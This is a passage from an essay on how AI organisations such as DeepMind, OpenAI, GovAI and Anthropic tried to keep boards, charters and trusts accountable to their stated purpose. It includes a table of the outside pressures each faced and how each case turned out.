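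The charge about accountability doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who belong to the community Torres criticises, signed a very similar accusation against Anthropic in November 2026.

### What protected the stated purpose

Founders tried to use boards, contracts and charters to keep their organisations accountable to their purpose. Several times, a company, a university or a government later pushed against that purpose.

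| Source of pressure | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google refused to make DeepMind more independent | A secret agreement and an ethics board | Google kept control |
| OpenAI's staff and Microsoft opposed Altman's dismissal | The board's legal power to dismiss him | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI tried to free its company from the nonprofit | Charity law, which two attorneys general could enforce | The nonprofit kept control but lost the cap on investors' returns |
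| Oxford limited what its research groups could do | GovAI could leave, but Bostrom's institute stayed | GovAI survived and the institute closed |
| The White House asked companies to delay British tests | Voluntary agreements with the companies | Britain lost access for 17 days |

Written promises failed when only the people who wanted to break them could enforce them. The attorneys general did better because they owned no shares in OpenAI and needed only a court to enforce their legal powers. OpenAI's directors also had legal power in 2023, but it was not enough because they needed the support of the company's staff.

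GovAI could leave Oxford because its main assets were its people, who could take their work with them, and new donors were ready to fund it. DeepMind could not leave Google as easily because it depended on Google's computers. An organisation that needs very expensive equipment therefore has to secure its independence before accepting it. This also applies to LawZero, which will rely on two governments for much of its money and computing power.

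A large gift can also protect an organisation from outside pressure, as Buterin's did for the Future of Life Institute. But that protection also shields the leaders from people who might correct their mistakes. Similarly, the Anthropic founders can use their majority of the votes to outvote a shareholder who wants more caution.

The Trust is meant to provide the correction at Anthropic, but it has less power than its four seats out of seven suggest. 凤凰网 reports that the board's nominating committee can object when the Trust fills one designated seat of the four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, and can send the decision to an employee vote. The founders choose the three directors the Trust does not. In a serious dispute, employees, most of whom own shares, could therefore decide who holds the seat the Trust needs for its majority.
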